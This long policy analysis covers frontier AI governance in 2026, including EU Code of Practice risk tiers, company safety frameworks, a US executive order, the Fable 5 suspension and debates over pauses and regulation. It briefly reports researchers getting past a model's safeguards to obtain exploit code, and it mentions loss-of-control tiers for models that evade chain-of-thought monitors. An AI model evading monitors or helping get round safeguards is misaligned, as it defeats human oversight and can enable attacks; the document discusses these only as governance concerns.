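The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test those models and to assess and reduce their most serious risks. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, explains in detail how a company can meet these duties.

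The Code requires developers to define risk tiers and base their decisions on them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document based mainly on the Code, shows how this could work. A developer always examines four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers according to what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. It then tests the model, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the risk before developing the model further, releasing it or using it.

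METR's sample tier for hacking shows how specific a tier can be. A model reaches it by solving, half the time, attack problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. It must also arrange identity checks, before release, for anyone who wants to use the advanced hacking abilities. The Code does not prescribe these figures, and METR warns that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

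Under the Code, the company still judges what risk is acceptable. A company whose model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would have to identify the model's risk tier and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The Code also makes some allowance for marginal risk by exempting from its security requirements any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

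Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test models, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers do not need permission to launch a model, so the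 AI Office would usually act after people had started using it.

### Why companies keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each comply with these laws through a document separate from their voluntary safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is its official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. OpenAI says its voluntary Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law, define catastrophe differently and apply to models regardless of how much computing they used. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and likewise kept its Responsible Scaling Policy for practices that exceed or differ from legal requirements.

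Keeping the documents separate also reduces legal risk, though OpenAI does not give that as a reason. California can penalise a large developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". Because OpenAI has named the new document as that framework, it can argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework does not in itself break the law. It published the new document less than four months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking California law by not following the Preparedness Framework.

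The separation is incomplete. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a promise in the Preparedness Framework could count as one. The new document also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves releases.

The two documents differ in what they require at the highest level of danger, the level that GPT-6 Astra reached in cybersecurity.

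| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Highest level for hacking | Critical | Tier 3, with almost the same definition |
| What OpenAI must do at that level | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | No special rule; OpenAI will not release any model with unacceptable residual risk until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk" |

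The legal document covers much smaller disasters than the voluntary Preparedness Framework, but this has little effect on when OpenAI must act, because their descriptions of dangerous capabilities are nearly identical. Only the Preparedness Framework includes an instruction to halt. If OpenAI had continued developing Astra in August without specifying any new safeguards, it would clearly have broken the Preparedness Framework but probably not the legal document, which at most implies that OpenAI must find the risk acceptable before continuing development.

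The legal document covers loss of control more completely than the Preparedness Framework does. It defines three tiers, and the second is for models that can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read their chain of thought. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for this. However, OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it has published no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU Code must always assess.

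### Do legal duties make promises firmer or vaguer?

California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company that promises fifty hours of testing by expert attackers on every dangerous model breaks the law if it stops after forty, but one that promises only "appropriate" testing takes almost no legal risk. The law requires companies to describe their approach to testing but sets no minimum amount.

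The wording of OpenAI's legal document fits this incentive. The company "may solicit" advice from outside experts, its risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, and it tailors safeguards to each model "as appropriate". It would be hard to prove that OpenAI had violated any of these statements.

Other parts of SB 53 push companies to be more specific, or at least more open. A large developer must address all ten subjects in its framework, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days of making it. Zhu found that companies had often failed to describe such changes clearly. A company that hid a material change to the framework SB 53 requires would now risk a penalty. But a company could still loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later.

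Events since the law took effect are consistent with the pessimistic view but don't prove it. xAI included numerical limits in the framework it adopted two days before SB 53 came into force, and removed them six months later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but gave reasons other than the law. OpenAI had removed its ceiling on residual risk in April 2025, before California passed the law. The maximum penalty of $1 million also seems too small to drive decisions like these. Larger penalties might make companies take their promises more seriously, but might also make them promise less.

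The EU Code is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires companies to define risk tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable. A company whose framework contained nothing definite would fall short of the Code, even if it followed that framework perfectly.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

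Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access, under which a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. Whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but had weak hacking abilities would not be covered.

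Under an explicit disclaimer in the order, nothing in the section on releasing models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short.

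### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power instead. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm on 12 June it received an export-control directive to block all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*.

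The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

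According to Anthropic, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter, and the government disclosed no specific threat. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", which suggests the dispute was partly about how far Anthropic had cooperated.

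Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, the letter lifting the controls recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organisations.

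The legal basis for the order is open to question. Export controls usually target defined uses, such as developing a weapon, but this order denied a whole service to an entire class of users. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the department probably could not have listed the models as controlled items instead, because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

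Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to how the government had made the decision. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government had asked for the limit, but OpenAI's framework did not require it, because the company had concluded that the most capable version, Sol, was below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Sol had found flaws in two browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself.

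OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* also gave a safety reason for a phased release: tests could not show every way people might use the model. But it said that government access of this kind should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

CAISI examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the source's description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

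### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in Lawfare in October, repeats a claim Conner had argued for in an earlier article for the Center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In Conner's view, no single step created a licence, but together the government's steps let it decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it first and when the public can have it. Conner argues that after what happened to Anthropic, other developers could not treat a government request as optional.

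The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", although the two organisations usually disagree about regulation. Cato considers this informal version worse than open licensing, because companies have almost no way to dispute a decision.

The executive order's disclaimer shows that the order itself created no licence, but Conner's claim is about what happens to a company that refuses. The only case to judge by is unusual, because Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. Another company might have expected gentler treatment. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, but two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models, it limited a release that it had planned to make widely available. For that period at least, "licensing in practice"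 seems a fair description.

It is harder to say whether the description still fits. Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the White House did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no right of access to those models.

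A government can publish the limit that triggers a review without revealing its tests. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that American export rules long did this for encryption. The rules stated which key lengths they covered, while the assessment methods stayed classified. Until officials publish something similar for AI models' hacking ability, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats competing developers alike.

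## Should developers decide for themselves?

Hardly anyone now argues that AI companies should govern themselves entirely. Dario Amodei, whose company wrote the first safety framework, warned in November 2026 that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). People disagree about how much to leave to the companies and whether the alternatives would be better.

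The case against self-governance has three premises. A company gains from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. It loses customers to rivals if it waits. It also writes, interprets and amends the rule that limits it. If all three are true, a company has the most reason to abandon its promise when a model is both very valuable and very dangerous, which is when others most need it kept.

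### The company gains and strangers bear the harm

If a company releases a model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, it collects the subscription fees, but most victims of an attack would have had no dealings with the company. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Felstead (2026) describes the risks of frontier AI as "borne largely by people who are not parties to any transaction". Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned in September 2026, according to WSVN's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

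The best reply comes from David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. He argued in a post on 13 September that developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face breach, he wrote, giving up some power for reliability was simply good business (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026)).

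Sacks is convincing about agents that damage their own users' systems, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits his account. He is much less convincing about weapons, because the victims of an epidemic would have to trace it to one model and prove that it would not have happened without the model's advice. Even if they won, the developer's shareholders could lose no more than the company was worth. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also looks to liability but wants Congress to strengthen it with civil and criminal penalties.

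### Rivals punish delay

Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause, and many of its competitors' employees agree. Felstead quotes an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and others, who called the race between developers a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. A developer may also believe it is more careful than the others and should therefore keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

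Amodei answers that companies can also compete to be safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy easily, such as publishing a risk report. Rivals would be much less willing to copy a delay of several months. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom.

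Sacks denies that the problem exists. "You guys are the frontier," he told Anthropic and OpenAI, arguing that the two have a duopoly and can slow down whenever they like. He leaves out Google. Even in a duopoly, both companies would have to slow down. If one acts alone, it has to trust the other to follow, and if they make an agreement, they risk forming the cartel that Sacks warned them against in the same post.

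Still, both companies have delayed work somewhat to their own disadvantage, so restraint is possible despite competition. Anthropic's own rules suggest how much competition limits that restraint. According to Stanton, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a much stronger model.

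### The company can rewrite the rule

Companies have read their rules narrowly, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, and rewritten them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Williams and Freund defend revision in general, because they expect today's frameworks to become inadequate as models improve and do not want the industry to settle on one approach too early.

They are right that the rules have to change, but that doesn't mean the company should be the only one able to change them. It could tighten the rules whenever it liked but let an outside body veto any change that loosened them. Anthropic already has a body that could do this, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

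### When does a promise hold?

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it would cost more than it gains. Roughly, the promise holds when:

**chance of detection × penalty > gain from early release**

In this invented example, a company has promised not to release a model until its safeguards are ready, which will take another three months. Releasing the model now would earn it an extra $200 million. There is a 20 percent chance that outsiders would discover the breach, in which case the company would lose $600 million as customers and staff left. The expected cost of breaking the promise is therefore $120 million (0.2 × $600 million), which leaves an expected gain of $80 million.

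| Situation (invented figures) | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected cost | Gain from early release | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | 20% | $600m | $120m | $200m | No |
| Rival releases first | 20% | $600m | $120m | $500m | No |
| Outside audit | 80% | $600m | $480m | $200m | Yes |
| Outside audit, but rival releases first | 80% | $600m | $480m | $500m | No |
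| Legal fine of $300m | 20% | $900m | $180m | $200m | No |
| Audit and fine, and rival releases first | 80% | $900m | $720m | $500m | Yes |

The rival's release raises the gain from rushing because customers who leave during the three months may not come back. (If the rival had already taken most of the market, the gain might fall.) An audit is enough to make the company keep its promise until the rival releases its model.

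If outsiders detect only one breach in five, California's maximum fine of $1 million would add just $200,000 to the expected cost of a breach. A European fine of $300 million would add $60 million, which is still too little to make the developer keep its promise. Combined with the audit, the European fine is enough, even after the rival's release.

However, the company can avoid all this by changing the promise first. Suppose openly loosening the rule would cost it $100 million in lost trust. The audited company with no rival would no longer gain by breaking the rule, but it would still gain a net $100 million by loosening it, and the auditor would have no breach to report.

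The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. If the early release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 billion, five times the company's original gain. Executives may care about that harm for its own sake, but a promise that depends on that concern gives outsiders little to rely on.

### What developers can do better than governments

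Sacks has argued that companies should manage safety risks themselves, and one good reason is that they know their models best. Anthropic could find the gap in its biological classifiers because it had the records, while a regulator would probably have had to wait for Anthropic to report it. This is a reason for companies to do much of the testing, but it doesn't follow that they should also decide how much risk other people must accept.

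Developers also do not always know enough to decide for themselves. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). If they are right, a company deciding alone cannot reliably tell either.

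Companies can also change their rules much faster than legislators can change laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described political institutions as very slow, but still concluded that governments should start making binding rules soon. He proposed that they treat frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory tests and the power to block or reverse a release (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

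METR hoped in 2023 that voluntary practice would give legislators something to copy, and it did. Williams and Freund describe the company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This is a strong argument for having let companies go first, but a weaker one for continuing to let them set their own limits, especially as California adopted the requirement to have a framework without setting any limits itself.

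Concern for its reputation can make a company keep a promise that no law requires. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work in August (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Coxon's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. But this pressure only works if outsiders can see what a company does. In 2025 Amodei argued that the law might have to require disclosure because companies' incentive to be open could change as their models became more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

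Mistral told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). Mistral publishes its models' weights so that businesses can add the controls they need. This gives customers more say, but it also lets criminals leave the controls out.

### The proposals of 2026

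| Proposal | Who would decide | What could hold a model back |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Not specified | Nothing yet; the signers want tools for slowing development |
| David Sacks's reply to the companies, September | Each company | Its own judgement, customers and the threat of lawsuits |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | Congress | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause until federal rules exist |
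| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's principles, November | The government | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| OpenAI's limits, November | Developers, by agreement | Reaching an agreed level of capability without adequate safeguards |

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, by SmarterX's count, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the signers' employers could support it without giving up much, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did. Amodei signed it himself, and OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face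 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is more useful as evidence about competition, because the signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone.

Amodei's plan is much more specific. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed evaluators inside each company, common standards among developers in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with countries such as China. His November essay also proposed legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine the models, and the government could block both public release and internal training. Amodei wants a defined process for such decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also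 wants limits on how fast AI can improve itself and on how fast the whole industry advances. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were still "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits, raise them over time, and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. One advantage over most thresholds is that developers could all calculate it in the same way. But better tools or further training might make a model far more dangerous without improving its predictions, so a developer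 could stay within the limit and still release the model that could coach a novice.

None of these plans is close to becoming law. In September Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed.

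### Two fears of regulatory capture

Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. He called an earlier proposal for a testing body, which he attributed to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China caught up (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

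Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. An audit that costs a large company a small share of its revenue could ruin a start-up. Liability, by contrast, grows with the damage a product does, and Amodei's September essay did not propose it.

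Congress could reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them, as California does for most of its safety duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources. Sacks also doubts METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties are a good reason to have several evaluators and to disclose who funds them. But METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, which an evaluator beholden to Anthropic probably wouldn't have done.

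Other critics fear that the companies will get overly weak rules. Westover and Sheffield warn that developers could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The best evidence for this fear is the bill Anthropic was circulating in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek a model's suspension, and only a judge of one federal court could order it. The bill would also override some state laws on AI risk, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Under such a law, the department would presumably have needed a judge's approval to take Fable 5 offline in June.

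The requirement that a risk be imminent is a more serious weakness, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement. A model that could coach a novice through an attack might be unacceptably dangerous for months before anyone could show that a particular attack was imminent. Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risk to the public" would cover that model, but his company's bill might not.

In a statement quoted by Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, admired Amodei's November essay but noted that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. As a fair test, he suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it.

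Both groups of critics could be right, since a law could be expensive enough to keep out small competitors and still too weak to stop a large one.

### Why can't the companies just agree to wait?

An agreement among developers would remove much of the competitive pressure, but American antitrust law may forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds without any weighing, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and selling their products.

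The most developed plan for such a pause is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The plan has four versions, and Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on which one the companies choose. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal agreement carries the most risk. A shared auditor that triggers the pauses would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work. A statute requiring the pause would remove most of the risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

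To trust a pause, companies need firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but all of these help a plaintiff prove that they made an illegal agreement. OpenAI's proposed limits would probably raise the same legal question if developers adopted them without a law.

The companies could argue that the pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Court called that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a closely monitored AI pause because the possible harm is catastrophic. A company would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and action by state prosecutors, who need not follow federal policy.

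Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law. He is right that a company can pause alone without an exemption. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and prefers guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Felstead's earlier Lawfare article proposed that the two agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies share test results, but only Congress could make a joint pause clearly legal. Developers who wanted to govern themselves jointly would therefore need the government's help to do so without legal risk.

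### "Anthropic is not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement against the company. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of undercutting its own safety pledges and said it had "lobbied for self-serving regulation", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* pointed out that some of them wanted AI to advance more slowly and others wanted it to advance faster.

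The complaint about broken pledges refers mainly to the promise to pause, which Anthropic did drop. The charge of racing is also partly supported by Anthropic's documents for investors, where it said that each version of Claude can help build the next, a "virtuous cycle" that could give it a competitive advantage. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about this process in public while going "pedal to the metal" in private.

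The label "not a safe AI company" is harder to assess, because the signatories did not say what a company would have to do to count as safe. Anthropic has scored at or near the top in most comparisons of safety frameworks, but these scores are relative, so it could be the most careful of the leading developers and still not be careful enough. Amodei wrote twelve days later that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

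Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the share sale, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Most investors had probably placed their orders before they could read the statement, but Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause had been public for nearly nine months.
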